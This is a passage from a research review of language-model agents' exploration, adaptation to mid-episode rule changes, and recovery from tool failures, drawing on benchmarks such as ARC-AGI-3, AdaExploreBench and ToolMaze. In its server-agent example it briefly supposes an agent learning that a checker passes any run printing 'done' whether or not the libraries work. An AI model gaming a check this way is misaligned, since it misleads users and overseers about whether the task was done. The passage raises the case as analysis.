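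One test uses a lock that opens with three different digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible codes. The agent has eight attempts, and after each digit it learns whether that digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or is absent. Suppose the first guess is 4-7-1, and the feedback is that 4 is in the right place, 7 belongs elsewhere and 1 is absent. The 7 must then come last, and the middle digit must be 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 9. This leaves seven possible codes and seven attempts, so an agent that tries each remaining code in turn will open the lock.

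The example also shows a limitation of the algorithm. Entering 2-3-5 would test three of the seven digits at once, but posterior sampling never tries that code because it can't be the right one.

With GPT-4o, this agent explored more effectively than the other language-model agents on the lock and in Wordle, although none of its prompts told it to explore. One of those other agents used the method of Monea and colleagues. Even with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other agents did not significantly outperform the GPT-4o posterior-sampling agent in Wordle.

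The models sometimes performed individual steps poorly. On the five-armed bandit from 2024, the model that proposed hypotheses favoured the arm with the most successes, and needed a temperature of 1.2 to explore more as Thompson sampling does. In a customer-service task, the description sometimes left out the true cause of the customer's problem. When the researchers made sure the description included the true cause, without revealing which cause was correct, the agent did far better than its rivals.

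The hardest test was a short version of RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem. The agent can collect a reward of 0.005 at the downstream end of a river or swim against the current for a reward of 1. Each attempt to move upstream has a 35% chance of success. GPT-4o failed because it couldn't keep the long description of actions and outcomes up to date. With o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, the agent did about as well as the standard algorithm, but it had trouble planning on a longer river. An agent that directly read its whole history found the large reward and kept collecting it in just over a quarter of its runs, and it settled for the small reward in 60%.

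### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a much broader test of exploration. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games that come without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for playing the games, describes them as visual puzzles on grids of 64 by 64 cells. Twenty-five games are public, and the organizers use a semi-private set of 55 more to evaluate models. Each game has several levels that share rules and add new ones.

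The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a actions, the agent earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. *VISTA* (2026), which describes another game-playing system, adds that the credit for a level can reach 115% if the agent uses fewer actions than people, while an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more.

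According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games, but frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. An agent that finished every level but needed ten times as many actions as people would score only 1%, so these low scores don't mean that the systems learned nothing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an early leader, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

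Some of the low scores came from the harness, the software that carries out a model's actions and builds its prompts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step.

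When OpenAI kept its model's reasoning and condensed older messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but these changes plausibly explain the gain, because an agent can't use anything the harness has deleted from its prompt.

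### GPT-6 Astra's results

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, one for each harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
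|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the ARC Prize leaderboard, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the same harness. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses.

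With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level. The games were unfamiliar and came without instructions, so Astra almost certainly had to discover at least some of their rules by acting. The general claim that language models can't explore, which is based on models from 2023 to 2025, therefore no longer holds.

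The games do not test every kind of exploration, however. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic, so an action always has the same effect in the same state. An agent can therefore learn that effect from a single try. In the hard bandit, an agent must return to an option that has done badly, because the poor result may have been bad luck. Astra's scores on the games provide no evidence about whether it can do this.

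### How much of the score is learning

An agent can use fewer actions without learning any faster, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. On OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize likewise says that Astra has become more efficient at learning to solve new environments.

Suppose people take 60 actions on a level, 20 to discover the rules and 40 to reach the goal. One agent might discover the rules in 5 actions and take 30 more to finish. Another might take 20 actions to discover the rules and 15 more to finish. Both finish in 35 actions and receive the same score, but only the first learned the rules faster than people did.

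Prior knowledge can also replace learning. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents another system for these games, notes that language models already know a lot about arcade and video games, including what objects usually mean and what the goal is likely to be. Guessing correctly from this knowledge saves many exploratory actions, but after a wrong guess the model can misread each new result as support for that guess.

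*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, separates discovery from planning by comparing a model's progress in the same game with and without the rules. *DiG-bench* also tests text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games to see how much of the difficulty came from reading the grids. People took no fewer steps than the models in these versions, which suggests that some of their lead in the original games came from visual and spatial reasoning.

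The difference between Astra's two scores is better evidence that it used information from the run. The model and the games were the same, but its best score was 37 points lower when the harness preserved less of its earlier work. Astra's notes also recorded which screen coordinates operated which mechanisms, which a player would normally have to find out by testing. However, the preserved work includes unfinished plans as well as discovered rules. When it is lost, the model has to repeat its planning, so the 37 points can't all be credited to learning.

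## Whether models adapt when the rules change during an episode

The controls in an ARC-AGI-3 game usually stay the same throughout the game, but on a real server someone may change the network, the permissions or the tools while an agent is working. Researchers imitate such changes with perturbations, which are changes they make to a task during an episode. To do well again after a perturbation, an agent has to notice that its results have worsened, doubt its old rule, test alternatives and settle on a new one. Of the abilities covered so far, adapting in this way is the closest to what an agent needs to recover from a disturbance.

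### How an agent can fail after a reversal

Suppose an agent downloads files from two sites. North works 90% of the time and South 20%. The agent has used North 20 times, with 18 successes, and South five times, with one success. Then the two rates swap without warning.

The agent may fail to notice the change. After ten more tries at North with two successes, North's average over the whole record is still 20/30, or 0.67, compared with 0.2 for South. If North keeps working once in five tries, its average will move toward 0.2 but stay above it, so an agent that compares overall averages may never switch. Recent results are a much better guide, because three failures in a row would happen one time in 1,000 at North's old rate and about half the time at its new one.

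An agent that notices the failures may still not doubt its rule, and may instead blame a busy network and keep retrying North. If it looks for alternatives, it may test the wrong ones, such as three other download commands that all use North. It may also try South once, hit the one failure in ten, and go back to North. Or it may discover that South works but still try North first for every download, which gets all the files but wastes a step each time.

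### Tools that stop working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) describes a test close to this example. Models running in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, received 90 requests to arrange meetings. The agent had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All 15 tools did the same job and had neutral descriptions, but only one group worked at any time. Tools in the other two groups returned only a bare failure message.

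Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each run from the same saved state in three versions: B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time. The first version is a control that separates the effect of the change from a model's ordinary mistakes. The table shows how many of the next 25 requests each model completed, averaged over 16 runs. To complete a request, the agent had to call at least one working tool, gather the necessary background information and avoid actions the user had not asked for.

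| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

An agent that tried one tool from each group would have found C within three calls, but all four models completed fewer requests than in the control. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, completed 99% of requests.

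The printed runs show failures at different steps. In one, DeepSeek settled on group A at the start and kept using it after both changes. When the tools failed, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning but did not look for another group. It took an afternoon time from a time-zone comparison tool, although the user had asked for the morning, and drafted the email. Ye counted this as a failure, but the agent's prompt did not define it as one, so the agent had little reason to doubt its routine.

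In its printed run, MiMo did search for an alternative, but only among tools it already knew. On the first request after the change, it called group A five times and group B three times without success, and it never tried group C.

GPT-5.5 usually found C but didn't settle on it. It called tools from all three groups in about half of the requests. This wastes calls, but it can be sensible if any tool may fail at any time, and Ye does not treat it simply as an error.

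Returning to a group that failed earlier counts as persisting with an outdated rule only if the agent had adopted that rule. Ye therefore checked which agents had settled on B before the change to C. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs, and whenever it failed to call C in those runs, it went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never settling on anything.

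The results for A are also less impressive than they look. MiMo kept calling A's tools while only B worked, so when A started working again, MiMo could complete requests without discovering anything.

Ye tried two remedies. The first was a clearer message saying that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. It barely changed how well GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek adapted, although this test had only four or five runs per model. The second was an added instruction to reuse the tool that had just succeeded and to switch to another group as soon as a tool failed. This worked much better for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which then called C at least once in every request after the change to C. MiMo and Gemini still did not call C in about half of these requests.

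In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek tried a tool from B, then one from A, then one from C within a single request, and used only C from then on. It could therefore take each step, but often didn't without the instruction. The instruction also specified when to doubt the rule and where to look next, so the model didn't have to work that out itself.

### A rule with several parts

In Ye's test, an agent only needs to find the group that works. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to a more complicated rule. In each of 256 episodes, the agent makes 96 decisions of the same kind, in 12 batches of eight. In one episode, for example, it supervises production and decides how strongly to intervene in a delayed order. It can keep the current schedule, rearrange the work, authorize overtime or move the order to another line.

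Each case has eight numbers, but only three, called factors, affect which action is best. Depending on the factor, a higher value favours either a stronger or a weaker intervention. The agent doesn't know which numbers are factors or which direction each one favours. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see the payoff of all four actions in each.

After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering and another number replaces it, a second factor reverses direction, and the third stays the same. The prompt keeps the agent's probes and the payoffs of its decisions but not the details of the cases it has decided. The agent can therefore tell from a fall in payoffs that something has changed, but it needs new probes to find out what.

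The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones, with partial credit for nearly optimal actions. Just before the change and again at the end, the agent also lists the factors and their directions. Wang and colleagues compared the two lists to see which parts of the change the agent had found. They ran the two GPT-6 models, Gemini and DeepSeek with high reasoning effort.

| Model | Score | Score with no change | Replacement parts found | Reversals found | Same list both times |
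|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 9 | 7% | 6% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 12 | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21 | 23 | 15% | 2% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 41 | 13% | 2% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 51 | 32% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 68 | 49% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 62 | 58% | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | – | 74% | 28% | 12% |

The first two models had hardly learned the original rule, so their scores had little room to fall. The other six dropped by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. They partly recovered, but in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their level before the change. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how much of this gap a careful person could have closed in the remaining five to seven batches.

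GPT-6 Sol scored nearly the same with and without a rule change, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The number of probes it made is clearer evidence that it responded to the change. It averaged 99 probes per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't.

### Why reversals were harder to find

In 17.7% of episodes, agents found both parts of the replacement (the factor that dropped out and the one that took its place) but missed the reversal. They found the reversal but not the full replacement in only 4.1%.

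Some of this difference comes from the scoring. To get credit for a reversal, an agent must have the factor's direction right both before and after the change, while each part of a replacement requires only one correct direction. Gemini found 73.6% of the replacement parts, so if finding a reversal were as hard as finding two replacement parts, it would have found about 0.736² = 54% of reversals. It found 28%. The same calculation gives 33% for GPT-6 Sol, which found 22%. For most of the weaker models, the estimate is close to the actual rate, so the evidence that reversals are especially hard comes mainly from the strongest models.

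In one printed run of the production task, GPT-6 Sol missed a reversal. Before the change, a falling rate of output called for a stronger intervention, and Sol had correctly identified this and the other two factors. After the change, a rising rate called for a stronger intervention instead. Sol tested this factor properly, with two probes that differed only in the output trend.

| Output trend | Keep schedule | Reorder work | Authorize overtime | Move to another line |
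|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.26 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| +1 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.33 |

When the output trend rose, overtime became more attractive and reordering less so, the opposite of the pattern under the old rule. But reordering was the best action in both probes, so an agent that compared only the best actions would have seen no difference. The trend values in the two probes were also close together relative to the possible range of −16 to 16. In the next batch, Sol had a case with a trend of −10.63 and chose the strongest intervention, which fit the old rule. The payoff was −0.33, compared with 0.5 for reordering. At the end of the episode, Sol named the new factor correctly but still gave the old direction for the output trend's effect.

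Sol had therefore treated part of its rule as uncertain and collected the evidence it needed, but it didn't draw the right conclusion. Background knowledge may have contributed, because it is natural to intervene more strongly when output is falling. Three people rated the plausibility of a sample of the changes, giving the reversals an average of 4.1 out of 5 and the replacements 4.6.

Payoffs in these tasks involve no chance, so if an agent repeats an old probe and gets a different result, the rule must have changed. Few models repeated old probes often. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per episode on average, and in two thirds of its episodes it gave the same list of factors before and after the change. Every model that recognized changes reasonably often tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated more probes.

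More probing did not by itself raise the scores. When Wang and colleagues forced seven of the models to probe before every batch, the average score fell slightly. When they left the details of decided cases in the prompt, it rose by 10 points. The extra examples evidently helped the models choose good actions without helping them work out how the rule had changed. Their average on Wang and colleagues' measure of identifying changes, which combines replacements and reversals, went from 23 to 21 out of 100.

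### Card sorting with and without a warning

Older models did much better in a simpler test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s to study how people adapt when a rule changes. The player matches each new item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether the match was correct, and has to work out which of the three features counts. The rule then changes without notice.

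In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 64 rounds of this test to 120 people and five models. The rule changed after every eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made significantly more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

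The four models that beat people also made more errors by following the old rule than in other ways, while people did the opposite. A nearly perfect player would show the same pattern as the models, so it need not mean that they adapted poorly. The first error after a change is almost unavoidable, because the player can't know that the rule has changed. Two rules then remain, and a guess between them is wrong half the time. An ideal player would therefore make about twice as many errors with the old rule as with a wrong new one.

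The instructions made the task easier by naming the three possible rules and stating that the rule would change from time to time. They also told the player that "if you receive error messages, it's time to adjust your rule," so the player did not have to work out that an old rule might stop applying. People received the same instructions, so the comparison between people and models is fair in that respect. But the models had the full record of earlier rounds in the prompt, including their own reasoning, whereas people had to remember what had happened.

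*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a version without the warning. The prompt explained that the cards had a shape, a colour and a number, but not that the matching rule could change, which it did after every 12 cards. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 models, most of them tested with three styles of prompt.

| Cards | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
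| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

The models learned the first rule well and then tended to fall back on sorting by shape, whatever the current rule was. Their high accuracy on cards 37 to 48, when shape was the rule again, is therefore poor evidence of adaptation, because a model that had never stopped sorting by shape would also do well on those cards.

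The number rule may also have been harder because two of the four cards in the printed prompt have the number 1 and none has a 3. Some items would therefore have had two matches by number and others none.

The best models adapted fairly well without being warned that the rule would change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview both reached 81% accuracy, compared with about 88% for an ideal player, who would make about one error while finding the first rule and 1.5 after each of the five changes. Even these two models did markedly worse on the third block of cards.

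### Reversals with noisy rewards

*Reflection-Bench* also includes a reversal like the one in the download-site example. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the probabilities swap after 20 rounds. The five models with the lowest scores did not change their behavior after the swap, but most models followed a simple strategy of staying with an arm after a reward and switching after a failure.

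This strategy reacts quickly to the reversal because the formerly good arm now fails four times in five. But it also makes the agent leave the good arm after every unlucky result. The agent leaves the good arm in 20% of the rounds it spends there and the bad arm in 80%, so it spends 80% of its rounds on the good arm overall. It earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per round on average, compared with 0.8 for an agent that stays on the good arm.

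*Reflection-Bench* scores a model by comparing how often it chose each arm with that arm's probability of reward. If the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time, a model that chooses it 80% of the time matches that probability, while one that always chooses it loses points. A high score is therefore evidence that the model responded to the reversal, but not that it handled the noise well.

Another task tested whether models could learn to expect reversals. One arm always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped every two rounds for 20 blocks. Switching after each failure earns a reward in only half the rounds, no better than random choice, because the arms swap again as soon as the agent has caught up. A player who spotted the pattern could win every round. None of the 16 models did, including o1-preview. The researchers do not report testing newer models on this task.

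### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in several ways that matter for the results. The age of the models can't explain why performance varies, since models from 2024 and early 2025 beat people at card sorting, while the newer GPT-6 Sol missed most of the reversals in *AdaExploreBench*.

| Test | Warning of changes | Alternatives to the old rule | Noisy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting, 64 rounds | Yes | 2 | No |
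| Card sorting, *Reflection-Bench* | No | 2 | No |
| Two-armed reversal | No | 1 | Yes |
| Groups of tools | No | 2 | No |
| *AdaExploreBench* | No | Dozens | No |

Noise makes a change harder to notice, as in the example of the two sites, and it probably contributed to the models' difficulties in Zhang and colleagues' drifting bandit. But it can't explain the worst results here, because Ye's tools and the payoffs in *AdaExploreBench* had no noise.

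The warning seems to matter more. The two card-sorting tests use the same three rules and share some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models as a group did much better with the warning. The warning wasn't the only difference, though, since Li, Zhang and colleagues also kept the models' earlier reasoning in the prompt. The added instruction in Ye's test is better evidence, because the tools and the changes stayed the same. It helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek a great deal and the other two models very little, so telling a model to expect a change is not always enough.

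The number of alternatives affects the later steps. A card player who doubts the old rule has only two others to consider. In *AdaExploreBench*, any of the three factors could drop out, any of five other numbers could replace it, and either of the remaining factors could reverse. That gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible changes, and the agent doesn't know that the change has this form. A server agent may face even more possible causes. No experiment here varied the number of alternatives on its own, so we don't know how much it adds to the difficulty.

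Familiarity may also help with card sorting. Descriptions of the test are common in psychology texts, so a model may have learned in training that the rule will change. Li, Zhang and colleagues disguised the cards as treasure chests to reduce this advantage. Familiarity can't be enough, though, because most models did poorly on the version in *Reflection-Bench*, which looks more like the original test.

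*Reflection-Bench* tested whether familiarity with similar tests helps a model, using Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur did no better than the original Llama model, and the paper takes this as evidence that exposure to similar tests gave it no advantage. But Centaur learned to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, rather than to earn rewards. People often stick with a solution that used to work, so a model that imitates them accurately could respond only weakly to a reversal. A weak response from Centaur would therefore be little evidence about how well models trained to complete tasks can adapt.

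## Which recoveries within-episode learning can explain

Language models often explore too little and adapt slowly when rules change, so when an agent does recover, it is tempting to conclude that it was pursuing a goal rather than learning by trial and error. For example, the server agent's install command stopped working, but a few steps later the agent had installed all twelve libraries. By this argument, the agent probably didn't learn its way out, so it must have been pursuing the goal of installing the libraries and found another way to do it.

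This argument has two steps, ruling out learning and then inferring a goal, and either can fail. Evidence of weak exploration counts against learning only if it makes recovery less likely under learning than under the rival explanations. That depends on what the agent could observe, how noisy its results were and what information it already had.

### When an error message names the problem

Suppose the sixth install command returns a message that the server can't reach the library site and that a local disk holds copies. The agent can recover by reading that message and trying one new command. We can learn almost nothing about this situation from bandit failures, because pulling one arm never reveals which other arm to try, and one result is rarely enough to identify the best arm.

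Noise has a large effect on how many tries an agent needs. Take two arms that pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the agent tries each of them n times. The observed averages differ by 0.2 on average, and the variance of that difference is (0.24 + 0.24)/n. Under the normal approximation, the worse arm comes out ahead 5% of the time when 0.2 equals 1.645 standard deviations:

0.2 = 1.645 × √(0.48/n), which gives n ≈ 32.5.

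The agent therefore needs about 33 tries of each arm, or 66 in total. If it tries each arm only once and breaks ties at random, it picks the worse arm 40% of the time. The same formula gives the number of tries needed for other pairs of arms, though it is rough when that number is small.

| Success rates of the two options | Tries of each for about 5% error |
|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 134 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 33 |
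| 0.9 and 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 |

In 2024, GPT-4 got stuck on bandit arms that take 33 tries each to tell apart. One try is enough to test an install command that always works or always fails.

Agents usually notice explicit errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time.

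Noticing an error doesn't guarantee recovery, however. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which one tool in a chain fails. In the prompt, they warned the models about possible failures and outlined ways to respond. After a visible error, the models recovered 81% of the time if a retry was enough, but only 38% if the failure was permanent. Similarly, on the earlier benchmark *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents could not reliably find a backup plan even when instructed in the message to try a different function.

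The position of the error message matters too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models repeated a call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary error, when repeating it was the right response. When software restated the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters completed 14.2 percentage points more of the ToolMaze tasks with visible errors. The advice's place in the conversation affected what the models did next, even when the advice was identical.

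Most of these agents had the information they needed but failed to act on it. An agent's score on a bandit task would not have predicted whether it would use that information.

A recovery from a visible error can also involve both learning and replanning. During the episode, the agent learns from the error message, without testing anything, that the site is unreachable. It then uses an earlier file listing to plan around the problem.

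### When the change is hidden and results are noisy

Now suppose that the server's connection has become unreliable. The usual command works 40% of the time and another command works 60% of the time, and neither returns a message that explains its failures. An agent planning toward the goal has no reason to look for another command until it learns that the usual one has become worse. A stored response needs a trigger, and a single failure is a poor trigger when even the better command fails 40% of the time. In this case, every explanation of a recovery depends on information from the run.

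An agent that explores weakly is therefore likely to stay stuck, whether it would have recovered by learning or by replanning. To take invented figures, suppose an agent that gathers evidence well would recover 60% of the time if it were learning and 60% if it were replanning, and that weak exploration lowers both rates to 20%. Recovery is still equally likely under either explanation, so it doesn't favour goal pursuit. The agent could also recover by luck, since if it abandons its usual command and picks one of two others at random, it will get the better one half the time.

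Replanning needs less evidence than learning when the planner already knows a good alternative, because it then only has to notice that the usual command has become worse. If nobody has told the agent which command now works better, a planner has to find out in the same way as a learner.

Hidden changes are hard to notice even without noise. In some of Kraishan's runs, a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated this as a problem 58.8% of the time, but when nothing was wrong, they still reported problems 26.8% of the time. If false alarms were equally common in runs with faults, the agents actually noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors. Telling two Claude models to check every result made no difference.

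Zhu and colleagues did find that their more detailed warning helped. The table shows the percentage of ToolMaze tasks that two of their models completed. With no failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 70%.

| Model and prompt | Visible, retry works | Visible, permanent | Hidden, retry works | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
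| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

For the hidden failures in the third column of figures, calling the same tool again would have returned a correct result. Gemini completed six times as many of these tasks with the warning, so it could retry the call but seldom detected the need to on its own. Both models had the same stated goal with and without the warning, so the goal alone did not lead them to detect the fault.

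Another approach is to make the hidden failure visible. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a program that attaches a note to a suspicious result, describing the problem and suggesting tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Because the note also suggests tools, better detection may not explain the whole gain.

Neither these faults nor the hidden rule changes in Wang and colleagues' paper involved noisy results. With noise, a model would need the repeated tries calculated above, and it would still have the difficulty of suspecting a change at all.

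Some apparent recoveries need no explanation, because the disturbance did not threaten the result. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a run of the same model without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs in which a tool returned a wrong value without signalling an error matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, even though the agents missed about four in ten of the wrong values. The fault occurred only once and changed what the tool reported, not the environment, so an agent could often finish the job without responding to it. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

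### When the remedy could be known or found by trial

Weak exploration does make learning a less likely explanation for a recovery if the agent could either have known the remedy from the start or found it by trial. The server agent, for example, may have remembered the file listing and gone straight to the local disk, or overlooked the listing and tried several sources until one worked.

Let replanning lead to recovery with probability 0.9 and learning with probability 0.3. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and are the only ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a recovered agent learned:

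(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

The recovery lowers the probability of learning from 50% to 25%. If learning also leads to recovery with probability 0.9, the probability of learning stays at 50%, and the recovery is not evidence for or against it.

The starting probability also matters. If learning had an 80% chance of being the explanation before the recovery, perhaps because the file listing was thousands of steps back, the original figures of 0.9 and 0.3 still leave it with a 57% chance afterwards.

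A figure as low as 0.3 needs evidence from similar tasks. It might be reasonable if the agent has dozens of possible remedies, if each works only some of the time, or if the right one has an unpromising name. It would be too low for a choice among three commands that either work or don't, since an agent can try all three in three steps. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models of 2026 can discover fixed rules by acting, which makes 0.9 more plausible for such a choice.

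The probability for replanning also needs evidence, which the tempting argument doesn't provide. ToolMaze gives a rough estimate. Its agents could see their available tools, and in three quarters of the tasks these offered another route to the same result. In the rest, the right response to a permanent failure was to stop. Despite the warning in their prompt, the models recovered from visible permanent failures only 38% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with 0.38 in the calculation raises the probability of learning from 25% to 44%. A model that explores poorly may be almost as poor at replanning, in which case its recovery is weak evidence of whether it learned or replanned.

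General ability does not reliably predict the missing figure. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues compared by size, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 18 points in completing tasks without failures, but only about 5 points in recovering from failures.

### Recovery without a goal

Even if the evidence rules out learning, the agent may not have been pursuing a goal, because a stored response could also have produced the recovery. Suppose the invented example also includes a stored response that leads to recovery with probability 0.9, and all three explanations start out equally likely. After a recovery, the probability of learning falls from 33% to 14%, while replanning and the stored response each rise to 43%. The recovery is evidence against learning, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations.

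In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that recovers largely in this way. They inserted errors into more than 50,000 recorded tool-using runs, had GPT-5 write recoveries, and trained several models on the result. When a tool fails during a run, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and applies the remedy listed for it.

On the main test, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures without the training or the lookup, 61.4% with training alone, and 89.68% with both. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, so the test may favour the style of recovery that GPT-5 had taught. But the results show that an agent can often recover by matching an error to a remedy, without searching for a new route to the goal.

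A stored response can also work on errors the agent has never seen. A general routine such as "retry, then switch tools, then stop and report" would fix many of them. Vuddanti and colleagues report that recovery carried over to new kinds of error, but the claim is hard to assess because most of their numbers for those errors are the same as in their main results.

Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a habit may get an animal to its goal, but the animal performs it more automatically, without the goal in mind. For example, a person who drives the usual route to work can get there without thinking about work.

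A language model can also take a step that looks like part of a plan but serves no purpose. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. Fetching the key when there is a locked door is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the model has some tendency to go to keys even when it doesn't need them.

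### Learning a new route to the same outcome

An agent can both learn and pursue a goal, though the argument above also treats these as mutually exclusive. In research on animals and people, goal-directed action has two components, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes as knowledge of what an action causes and the value of that outcome. An animal usually has to act to learn what its actions cause. Accordingly, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, describe the goal-directed system as one that learns how actions lead to outcomes.

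The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two classic experiments that separate these ingredients. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers the food whether or not the rat presses. The rat presses less, so it has learned that pressing no longer makes a difference. In the other, a rat learns to get one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of one food. If the rat is acting for the outcome, it should make less effort to get that food, even though the lever and chain work as before.

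During a run, the server agent might discover that it can get the libraries from the local disk, which is a new means to the outcome the user asked for. It could also learn which outcome earns the reward. For example, it might discover that the user's checking program approves any run in which the installer prints "done", whether or not the libraries work. This could lead the agent away from the original goal.

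A bandit task combines these two kinds of learning because its only outcome is the reward. In the server job, the user has already named the outcome, so the agent can recover by learning only how to reach it. If it tries three mirror sites, reads each error message and settles on the site that works, it has learned within the episode in order to reach a goal. Evidence for or against learning therefore does not settle whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

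### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A recovery rate is a poor measure of goal pursuit because it also depends on ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

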